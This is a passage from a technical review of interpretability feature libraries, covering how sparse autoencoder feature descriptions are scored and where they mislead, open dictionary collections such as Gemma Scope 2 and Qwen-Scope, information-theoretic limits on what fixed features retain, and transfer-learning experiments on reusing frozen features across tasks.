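The next step is to score the description on other passages. In the original method, simulation, a language model uses the description to predict the entry's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the model is given a mixture of passages and predicts which ones activate the entry. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the entry. A description that gets the word right but misses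 the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

A low score doesn't prove that an entry is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues found an entry with a detection score of only 0.6. The passages that activate it have no simple description, but it makes the model write words related to reputation. They therefore also score descriptions by an entry's effect on what the model writes.

### What a good score does not show

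A description can be much too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit, found by the 2023 team, that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" got a high score. A test that compares activating passages with random ones can miss this error because few random passages contain "stop". The problem also affects recent SAEs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared descriptions with exact search patterns and found about half of the descriptions essentially perfect and the rest too broad to varying degrees.

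This means that a zero from a library entry is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose an entry named "complaints about taxes" is active only on complaints about property tax. A researcher who uses it to count tax complaints in letters to a city council will miss all the complaints about sales tax, and won't be able to tell this from the entry's high score.

A description can also fit many entries equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 expert-named entries from SAEs for two small language models. The experts used only 235 different names, and 82% of the entries shared their name with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 entries. Some repetition is unavoidable, since the entries came from many layers of two models and a similar feature can appear in each. But ten entries named "she" came from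 a single place in one model. The experts sometimes added notes such as "scientific contexts", which automatic naming would have to include in the description itself. McCann proposes testing whether a description distinguishes an entry from the most similar ones, which ordinary detection tests don't check.

The test passages themselves can reveal the correct answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a small scoring model trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. Scores also depended on how the passages were cut from longer texts. The absolute score on such data is therefore a poor measure of a description's quality, although the study did not show that rankings of entries were wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the naming and scoring procedure account for most of the variation in scores,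 so the average scores of two collections may differ mainly because their makers tested them differently. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also score close to those trained on normally trained networks, which is a reason to look for other evidence that the features are real.

Better procedures for describing features help to some extent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), AI agents proposed several competing descriptions and tested them on specially written prompts. The resulting descriptions were better than those written in one attempt.

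### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind made the first large open collection, Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, a family of language models that anyone can download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million entries in total, many of which probably overlap. The SAEs cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most layers have separate dictionaries for three places: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token by itself; and the residual stream, the running total to which both are added. Dictionary sizes range from about 16,000 entries to a million.

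Training the collection took more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Few universities could repeat this training, so publishing the dictionaries saves other researchers a lot of work.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version tuned for chat (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 entries for each of the three places, at two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of dictionaries, with up to a million entries for the residual stream. The 27-billion model has 62 layers, so its basic version alone has 62 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 744 dictionaries, not counting the extras. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the whole project involved about 110 petabytes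 of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

McDougall and colleagues again used JumpReLU but changed the training in several ways:

- The sparsity charge grows with the square of the distance from a target number of active entries, so training aims at that number.
- Another charge falls on entries that are active too often. It can remove all entries that are active on more than 10% of tokens.
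- A method called Matryoshka training makes the early part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations by itself, as well as the whole. This helps against feature absorption, in which a narrow entry takes over cases from a broad one. For example, an entry for cars might fall silent on taxis because another entry covers them.
- The dictionaries for the chat versions start as copies of the basic ones. Further training then uses the chat models' own replies to users' prompts.

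The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers use them to trace how one feature leads to another.

The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use and adapt the dictionaries, including commercially, as long as they give credit. But an SAE takes activations as input, so a user also has to run Gemma, which has its own terms of use, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes. To load a dictionary, the user specifies the model, the layer, the place within it, the size and the sparsity. For most purposes, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 entries with 30 to 60 active at a time. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority but still hoped the tools would be useful.

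### Collections for other models

*Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the largest of the new 2026 collections described here. It covers only the residual stream, at every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Each dictionary has 32,000 to 128,000 entries and uses the top-k rule with k set to 50 or 100. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active entry for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. The entry's name correctly described its effect as well as its inputs, though a single example doesn't show how often names describe both.

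In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, another group at Alibaba (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. The SAEs for the two smaller models cover all three places in every layer. The group announced the collection in June 2026 and promised to release the weights in the following months. Goodfire, a company that sells access to model internals, offers dictionaries for Meta's Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. All these collections use the same basic method, but an entry number in one has no relation to the same number in another.

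### Neuronpedia and its labels

Most people can look at these features without downloading anything. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as a public database with free tools. Users can search for features by description, see passages that activate them, test their own text, and change a feature's value to see how the model's output changes. The site hosts Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, among others. Neuronpedia released its code as open source in March 2025, along with 4 terabytes of data (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*).

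Neuronpedia's descriptions need checking before anyone relies on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of an entry described there as third-person singular verbs. New text written to fit that description didn't activate the entry, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Karne (2026) tested descriptions for Gemma Scope 2 on translated sentences in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Serbian suited the test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose descriptions were about content. These features failed to respond to Serbian versions of the sentences up to four times as often as to English rewordings. They also failed to respond to Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as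 often as to Latin text.

The fourfold gap is probably too large, as Karne acknowledges, because an entry had to respond to the English original to be included. The comparison between the alphabets doesn't have this bias, since neither Serbian version was used to select entries. A researcher who counted complaints about taxes in a multilingual country could therefore find fewer in one group's letters only because of the alphabet they were written in.

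### What carries over to another model

A user can use a published dictionary on any text and for new tasks without training anything. The text has to go through the model the dictionary was made for, and the activations have to come from the same layer, and the same place in that layer, as the ones used to train the dictionary.

A dictionary entry for cars in one model may not correspond to anything meaningful in another, even if both have the same number of dimensions, because nothing in ordinary training makes two models use the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. If we multiply all the embeddings by some matrix M and put the inverse of M into the weights that come next, the model's output stays the same, but the directions change.

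Further training of the same model is usually a smaller problem. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On the chat version, dictionaries made for the base version worked almost as well as dictionaries made for the chat version itself, except at the deepest layer. The test measured how well the model worked when its activations were replaced with reconstructions, but did not check whether the features' names still fitted.

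To reuse a dictionary on a different model, researchers have tried translating that model's activations into a shared space. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains separate encoders and decoders for four models of about a billion parameters around one dictionary. It can later attach another model without changing the dictionary or its descriptions. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), a shared SAE with 32,768 entries was used for four model families and then for a fifth, OLMo, without further training of the SAE. It kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the benefit of SAEs made for each model separately. These percentages use zeroed activations as the baseline. The same kind of comparison made the GPT-4 dictionary look almost perfect, so the real loss may be larger than it appears.

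These methods still require some training for each new model, and many people make new dictionaries instead. Qwen-Scope includes dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B. The newer Qwen3.8-27B has the same number of layers (64) and dimensions (5,120), but *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* provides 64 new dictionaries for it, trained only on text about programming. Each used 110 million training tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for those in Gemma Scope. The features in new dictionaries also need new names, which someone has to check.

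## Theory of what a fixed set of features leaves out

Every feature in a library is a function of the input, whether it comes from a car detector or a sparse autoencoder. It therefore can't hold more information about an outcome than the input does. This is the data processing inequality:

I(φ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

X is the input, φ(X) its features and Y the outcome. I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If street photographs contain no information about residents' savings, neither do any features computed from them.

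Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the rule to the language model BERT. If no two sentences produce the same activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence itself. By this measure, features can at best match the raw input. They are useful because they make the information in raw pixels or words easier to extract.

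### Lost, or only out of reach

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to the prediction rules that someone is able to use. If V is the set of those rules, the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that a rule in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear formulas, it measures what a linear probe can use, and good features can raise it. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. A decrypted message contains no more information than the encrypted one, but only the decrypted one is any use to a reader. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar point about AlphaZero,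 a program that learned board games from their rules and its own play. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any human.

A library can fail a task in two ways. It may give identical feature values to two inputs that need different answers, in which case no probe can distinguish them. Or the values may differ, but in a way that the chosen kind of probe can't use.

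Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, define the minimum information a library must keep. Given a list of tasks, they group two inputs together if every task has the same answer for both. The features may merge inputs within a group but must keep the groups apart. If the only task is to say whether a photograph contains a car, there are two groups. A second task, to say whether it contains a parked car, can split the photographs with cars into two groups, and a library that had merged parked and moving cars could not do the second task. Adding tasks can only split groups, never merge them, so only a library that keeps all inputs apart is sufficient for every conceivable task.

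Language models do keep different prompts apart, at least in their full activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. Random starting weights fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and ordinary training never moves them into it. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same activations.

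The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. According to *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), the smallest separations can shrink a lot with long prompts or in models stored at low precision. A small library also keeps far less information than the full activations, so two very different streets can have the same values on the 12 street features that Fan and colleagues used.

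Meng and colleagues also give an example of information that is present but unusable. They applied reversible changes of coordinates to a frozen network's features and trained a new classifier on the results. When all inputs shared one change, the classifier scored 0.4099, compared with 0.4096 for the original features. When each input had a different change, it scored 0.0154, and undoing the changes restored the score to 0.4096. A data table that mixed entries from two models' dictionaries under the same entry numbers would have a milder version of this problem.

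### The counterexample of Yang, Zhang and Bottou

*These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) shows that a network trained on a broad mixture of data may lack features needed for some part of the mixture. In its example, a network can compute only two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and applies a linear formula to them. Depending on its training, the network may use both features, one or neither.

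Four toy distributions contain four kinds of input in different proportions. Two kinds have a positive label and two have a negative one. The last column of the table gives each kind's share in a mixture of 40% distribution 1, 30% distribution 2, 25% distribution 3 and 5% distribution 4.

| (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | Dist. 1 | Dist. 2 | Dist. 3 | Dist. 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.275 |
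| (−1, 0) | positive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.225 |
| (0, +1) | negative | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.300 |
| (0, −1) | negative | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.200 |

For example, the share of (+1, 0) is 0.40 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/4 + 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.275.

Each distribution is easy to classify by itself. In distribution 1, φ₁ is 1 for every positive input and 0 for every negative one, so a classifier can use φ₁ alone. The same feature works for distribution 2 with the sign reversed, and φ₂ works for distributions 3 and 4.

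No linear formula gets the whole mixture right. With a score of aφ₁ + bφ₂ + c, the scores of the two positive points add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two negative points. One sum would have to be above zero and the other below it. At least one point must therefore be wrong, and the cheapest to give up is (0, −1), with a share of 0.200. The formula

score = 0.5 − φ₂

does this. It gives 0.5 for both positive points, −0.5 for (0, +1), and 1.5 for (0, −1), which is the only mistake. It doesn't use φ₁ at all. A formula with φ₁ alone would have to give up (−1, 0) and be wrong on 22.5% of the data.

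Suppose the network therefore keeps φ₂ and drops φ₁, and we then freeze it and train a new linear probe for each distribution. On distributions 3 and 4, the new probes make no errors. On distributions 1 and 2, which made up 70% of the training mixture, half the inputs are positive with φ₂ = 0, a quarter are negative with φ₂ = +1, and a quarter are negative with φ₂ = −1. A linear probe on one feature has only one threshold, so at best it misclassifies one of the negative quarters, which is 25% of the data. A network trained directly on either distribution would make no errors.

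A fairly small change in the mixture weights, to 0.45, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10, reverses the result. The lightest point is then (−1, 0), the best formula uses only φ₁, and the new probes fail on distributions 3 and 4 instead.

Yang and colleagues describe the missing information as lost. In this example it is only out of a linear probe's reach. φ₂ is 0 for every positive input and either +1 or −1 for every negative one, so its absolute value determines the label. A probe with two simple non-linear units could compute

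max(0, φ₂) + max(0, −φ₂)

and make no errors on any of the four distributions. Yang and colleagues exclude this by assuming that adaptation can only reweight the features linearly. The network has truly lost something else, the difference between (+1, 0) and (−1, 0), because φ₂ is 0 for both. None of the four distributions requires that difference, but a new task might.

### The assumptions, and today's large models

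The example depends on a bias towards few features, because accuracy alone doesn't rule out φ₁. The formula 0.5 − φ₂ + 0.1φ₁ makes the same single mistake. Networks also usually train on cross-entropy, which depends on how confident the predictions are, not on how many are wrong. Under that loss, the best linear formula for this mixture gives φ₁ some weight, because (+1, 0) is more common than (−1, 0). Yang and colleagues prove that a feature correlated with the label in one part of a mixture stays correlated with it in almost every mixture. They argue that training discards such features anyway, because it prunes any that don't quickly reduce the error.

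For this they rely mainly on Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights a little after each random sample of the data. With large steps, the error stops falling for a while, and the noise from the sampling gradually shrinks whatever the network doesn't need to fit the data. Theory establishes this for diagonal linear networks, which simply multiply each input number by two weights and add up the results. For deeper networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues offer a conjecture supported by experiments.

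They also use "sparse" differently, to mean that few features are active on a given input, whereas Yang's argument requires the network to have few features in total. A language model can easily meet one condition without the other. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 has millions of entries, only a few of them active on any token. Many entries may be duplicates or artefacts, but such a model does not seem to have kept a minimal set. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that toy models without superposition represent only the most frequent features, and argues that large language models are probably not in that regime.

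The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, matters too. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compared image networks trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, with networks trained with SGD or Adam, a long-standing default. Linear classifiers on the frozen features did at least as well with Muon as with the other two in all eight combinations of network and task. A result about SGD with large steps therefore may not carry over to a model trained differently.

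Better evidence supports the weaker claim that networks learn easy features before hard ones. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes this in language models. Once a model recognises a familiar phrase, its loss on the passage drops, even if it has not learned the passage's meaning or reasoning. In large models, this bias probably affects the order in which features appear, and which rare or difficult ones never appear, more than it restricts the model to a few features.

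Yang and colleagues also assume that the network still makes errors on its training data. They say that a network with no errors would have learned every feature. Language models trivially meet the assumption, since nobody can predict every next word, but most of their remaining error may come from the unpredictability of text rather than from missing features. A network with no errors can also lack features, because if two features each predict the label perfectly, it needs only one of them. Meng and colleagues trained three kinds of network on pictures of simple shapes, five times each, and all 15 networks reached exactly 100% accuracy. On new tasks with few labelled examples, the three kinds averaged 0.641, 0.604 and 0.603. With all the labels available, the gaps shrank to 0.004 or less, which suggests that the lower-scoring networks still held most of the information, but in a form that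 was harder to use.

Finally, they treat fine-tuning, which means further training of all the weights, as if it were a linear probe. If the weights w change only slightly, to w′, the new output is approximately

f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) + Σⱼ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ) · ∂f/∂wⱼ.

Each derivative ∂f/∂wⱼ is a fixed function of the input, so fine-tuning only chooses the coefficients of a linear formula whose features are these derivatives. There is one for every weight in the network, far more features than a probe on the last layer has, and fine-tuning may therefore recover a dropped feature. Suppose φ₁ reaches the output as γuφ₁, where γ and u are weights. If u is 0 but γ is not, the derivative with respect to u is γφ₁, and fine-tuning can restore φ₁. If both weights are 0, both derivatives are 0 and fine-tuning can't restore it.

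For a frozen library with linear probes, the linear assumption holds by definition. For large models, whether it holds depends on how much further training they get. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) distinguishes "lazy" fine-tuning, where the linear approximation applies, from "rich" training on the new task, which can change the hidden features substantially. A model trained further on a large new dataset may well acquire features that a library made from the old version won't have.

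### Which directions a classifier learns

The counterexample shows that a network can drop a useful feature, but says little about which features real training produces. In a mathematical analysis that they first presented in 2025, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, answer this for a simple network. It has one layer of features,

F(x) = σ(Wᵀx),

where σ is a non-linear function, and a linear classifier on top. The weights W start out random and training takes a single step. The analysis is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes exact as the number of examples, the size of the inputs and the number of features all grow in proportion.

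For each pair of training classes i and j, define

βᵢⱼ = (sum of the inputs in class i − sum of the inputs in class j) / n,

where n is the number of examples. With equally large classes, βᵢⱼ points from the average of class j to the average of class i. Yoo and colleagues prove that the features after training consist of two main parts. One is the random features that the network started with. The other, which they call the spike component, depends on a new input x only through the products βᵢⱼᵀx, which measure how far x lies along each of these directions.

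Suppose the training classes are cars and buses, which differ on average in length but not in colour. Then β points along length. If the new task is to separate red cars from blue cars of the same length, the trained part of the features is identical for both, so the classifier can use only the random part to separate them. The random part can still be useful, as Donahue and colleagues' test of an untrained network showed, but training has added nothing for this task.

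The analysis also covers new classes that do differ along β. When there are two training classes, the features of a new class with mean μ cluster more tightly as |βᵀμ| grows. Two new classes move apart if their values of βᵀμ have opposite signs, meaning that the old classifier would assign them to different training classes, and move closer together if the signs are the same. For example, a network trained on cars and buses may separate vans from coaches but push two kinds of small car together.

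Another mechanism doesn't rely on a bias towards few features. The network learns the differences between its training classes, and K classes provide at most K − 1 independent differences. A two-class network of this kind gains one direction, and a thousand-class network gains up to 999. More classes help only if they add directions that matter for the new inputs.

Experiments with deeper networks on photographs of cars, birds, products and clothes mostly agree with the theorem. Yoo and colleagues took pictures from classes not seen in training and tested whether each picture's nearest neighbour, measured by the network's features, belonged to the same class. In 29 of 32 comparisons, training on the same type of object gave the better result. Adding all the ImageNet classes to the training data had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones. However, the theorem covers only one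 step of training with a squared-error loss. Modern networks take many thousands of steps, during which later layers can combine directions in ways the formula doesn't describe.

### When broad training should keep most useful features

Theory suggests that a general library is possible under some conditions. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that hidden factors, such as colour and position, generate each input. Under this assumption, a network that reaches the lowest possible classification loss learns features that equal the hidden factors up to a linear transformation. A linear probe could therefore recover every factor, including unlabelled ones.

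The theorem assumes that there are many classes, well spread out in the space of factors, that each class's inputs scatter evenly around a centre, and that different factor values always give different inputs. The toy example of Yang and colleagues has only two labels, so it falls outside these conditions. A linear classifier with two labels uses a single direction of its features, and everything else can disappear without affecting its predictions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its training can use every dimension.

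Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derived a similar result for next-token prediction. If hidden concepts c generate the text, a well-trained model's activations for a text x are approximately

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts. The result requires enough sufficiently different tokens, and the concepts must be nearly certain once the context and the next token are known. These conditions are more realistic for language than those of a two-label classifier, but the result is weaker than it looks. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, and the matrix A has to squeeze them into a few thousand activations. Some differences between the log-probabilities must then vanish, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that a probe can recover every concept.

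Training without labels can also capture patterns that training with labels misses. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) found that, in a simplified model, labels for whole sequences may provide no local signal about certain patterns of attention between tokens, while filling in masked tokens does provide one.

The amount of data matters as well, because it determines which features are worth their complexity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A model's total cost is

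L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N the number of examples, and D the average number of extra bits per example due to imperfect predictions. Suppose that a model using only the background of bird photographs has L = 100 and D = 0.5, and one using the shape of the bird has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. The background model is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and the shape model after that. In tests on images of digits with added colours and patterns, networks switched features in the order that this account predicts. More varied data makes the switch come earlier, because a shortcut that works in one setting fails in another.

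With still more data, the best model also uses complicated cues that are specific to one setting. Marty and colleagues consider this a danger because such a model can fail in other settings. It is less of a problem for a library, because a new probe can give those features no weight, as long as its own training data show that they are unreliable.

The same formula gives an idea of which features even a very large model may lack. Suppose that a feature takes a million bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit on one token in a million. It saves 0.0000001 bits per token on average, so it is worth learning only if the model trains on more than 10 trillion tokens. A feature for a common object such as a car is worth learning with far less data, but a feature for a rare condition may not be, even if the condition matters a great deal to a few people and the training data contain many examples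 of it.

An incomplete library can still be better than starting afresh. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) proved in *Features are fate* that, for deep linear networks, transfer outperforms training from scratch when the pretrained features represent the new task well. In this theory, a library's value therefore depends on the task. Someone with few labels may not know in advance how well the features represent that task.

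## Experiments and field studies that reuse one set of features for many tasks

One direct way to test reuse is to train new layers on top of frozen ones, as Oquab's team did, and compare the result with a network trained on the new task from the start. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues used this test in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes randomly into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then, for every n from 1 to 7, they copied and froze the first n layers of one network and trained new upper layers on the other half's classes.

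A control experiment used layers copied from a network already trained on the same classes, so any drop in accuracy could not come from features suited to a different task. Accuracy still fell, mainly when the network was split after layer 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and training the new upper layers did not recover that arrangement.

The first two layers, which detect edges, colours and simple patterns, transferred almost perfectly. From layer 4 on, accuracy dropped clearly. Up to layer 5, most of the loss came from separating layers that had adapted to each other, and in layers 6 and 7 most of it came from features specific to the old classes. The loss was much larger when the tasks were less similar. Freezing all seven layers lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points with random halves, which both contain cats and dogs, and by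 about 25 when one half held man-made things and the other natural ones.

When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning, the networks beat those trained only on the new classes by 1.6 points on average, even though each half of the data had about 645,000 pictures. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the control networks trained just as long. This is evidence against the broad form of Yang and colleagues' claim that a fine-tuned model will fall short of one trained directly on ample data. They treat fine-tuning as a linear probe, but 450,000 further training steps can change a network far more than a probe can.

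### Setting the correlation between two tasks

In the ImageNet experiment, "similar" meant only that both halves contained related classes. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) built pictures that let them control exactly how two tasks were related. Each picture has one digit on the left and one on the right. One user trains a network to name the left digit, and a second user then retrains its last layer to name the right one.

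With probability β, the right digit is the same as the left. Otherwise it is a random digit. For any particular digit, such as 7, the probability that it appears on both sides is

β · 1/10 + (1 − β) · 1/100.

Subtracting the 1/100 expected by chance leaves 9β/100. Dividing by the variance, 9/100, gives a correlation of exactly β.

The second user's accuracy rose steadily with β for both kinds of network in the study. But part of this rise is weak evidence about the features, because simply repeating the left digit gives the right answer with probability β + (1 − β)/10, which is 55% when β is 0.5. At β = 1 the two tasks have the same answer, so the old network already solves the new task.

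The results at β = 0 are more informative, because the left digit then gives no help. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Even when Mohamud and Brink set the first network's starting weights on the right half of the picture to zero, retraining its last layer gave about 49% or 69% accuracy on handwritten digits, depending on what was on the left, and about 20% on photographed house numbers. Ordinary random starting weights gave similar results. The network thus kept some information that was unnecessary for its own task, enough for easy digits but not for hard ones. Retraining more layers helped most when β was low.

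They also tried real photographs. A network trained to tell dogs from cats could tell camels from beds, and cattle from beds, with high accuracy and no retraining. It did slightly worse than chance on coffee and coins. Mohamud and Brink suggest that dogs, camels and cattle are mostly photographed outdoors, and cats and beds mostly indoors. They didn't measure this, but if they are right, the network was classifying photographs by their background and would fail on a camel photographed in a stable.

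### Recovering features after training with a misleading cue

A link between a feature and a label is spurious if it holds in the data but fails elsewhere. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on such a link still learns the real feature. Each picture in their experiment shows a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder in the bottom half, such as a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half always determines the label. In training, the digit agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the pictures.

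After training, they froze the network and fitted a new linear probe on a balanced set, in which the digit no longer predicts the label. They scored the probe on the combination of top and bottom it handled worst. At 99% agreement, the probe reached 94% on clothes, compared with 97% for a directly trained network, and 81% on cars and trucks, compared with 90%. Yang and colleagues cite these results as evidence of lost features.

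Those gaps probably overstate the loss. The reference network in Kirichenko's experiment trained on pictures with the top half blacked out, and its test pictures also lacked the distracting digit. The probe used features of pictures that still contained that digit. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the recovered accuracy as almost matching the best possible.

Their results with photographs of birds were even better. They trained on pictures in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land. On test pictures with unusual backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group was 73.8%. When they replaced the background with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7% without retraining, and a network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. But these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the useful features before the misleading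 training began.

A cue that never fails during training does more damage. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested such a cue with a similar mixture of digits and small photographs. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, compared with 88% for the baseline. The network still distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time, so it had mostly lost the finer distinctions within those groups. The cue also has to be easy to learn. In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), networks did not rely on a cue that was harder to learn than the real feature, and they scored above 98% when it was removed. When the cue was easier to learn than the real feature, removing it reduced their accuracy to close to chance.

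A few counterexamples in the training data can make a large difference to a feature library. If every truck in the data is in a depot and every car is on a street, the library may lack a good feature for trucks.

### Small models trained from scratch on DNA

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of pretrained models with networks trained only on a task's own data. Their paper, *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, covers DNA, satellite images and forecasting. For the DNA tasks, they started with two standard convolutional networks and used an automatic search to choose, for each layer, how wide a stretch of the sequence each unit covers and how far apart its inputs are.

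The networks trained from scratch averaged a score of 0.761 over 18 tasks, such as predicting chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. The best pretrained model, Caduceus-PH, averaged 0.725. A model with 2.5 billion parameters averaged 0.697, only slightly more than the 0.694 of an untuned standard network with 2 million parameters.

The results only partly support the usual summary that small models beat large ones. The strongest pretrained competitor, Caduceus-PH, was smaller than the searched networks, with 1.9 million parameters compared with up to 10.5 million. The searched networks' lead also came largely from tasks about chemical marks. Their average rank over all tasks was 3.69, nearly tied with the 3.81 of a pretrained model with 500 million parameters.

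The result is weak evidence that the pretrained models lack features, though Yang and colleagues interpret it that way. Xu and colleagues compared fine-tuned models, not frozen features, and the searched networks had an architecture fitted to each task. A pretrained model could hold all the needed information and still perform worse because its architecture suits the task poorly. Most of the pretrained models also learned from raw DNA, not from a mixture that included the test tasks, so the comparison doesn't match the setting of Yang's theory. Older networks designed for particular DNA problems don't share the searched networks' advantage. *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025) found that two of them did well on some tasks but were less consistent than pretrained models across many.

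In the other two fields, pretraining was slightly ahead. The best satellite model scored 78.8, and the searched networks scored 77.9. In forecasting, the best pretrained model had an average error of 0.538, compared with 0.551 for a classical formula with 513 parameters. Even with only a fifth of the training data, which should favour pretraining, just two pretrained models on DNA tasks and one in each of the other fields beat the networks trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues' results are a good reason to train a simple model on the task itself before relying on a general set of features.

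### Joining several networks

Two networks trained on the same pictures from different random starts may learn different features. To make use of this, Zhang and Bottou (2023) trained four copies of ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and fitted a single linear probe to their concatenated features. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the probe reached 46.6% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for one wider network with as many parameters as the four combined. On ImageNet, the difference was less than one percentage point.

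Yang and colleagues tested the same idea with a fixed number of training steps split among the networks in each group, so each network in a larger group trained for less time. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent.

| Networks joined | Steps per network | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 |
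| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

The advertised "9%" improvement is the 9.2-percentage-point gain on iNaturalist from using four networks instead of one. With five networks, the gain is 12.5 points. Joining more networks doesn't improve accuracy on the original task, ImageNet, so someone who judged the features by that accuracy alone would see no reason to do it.

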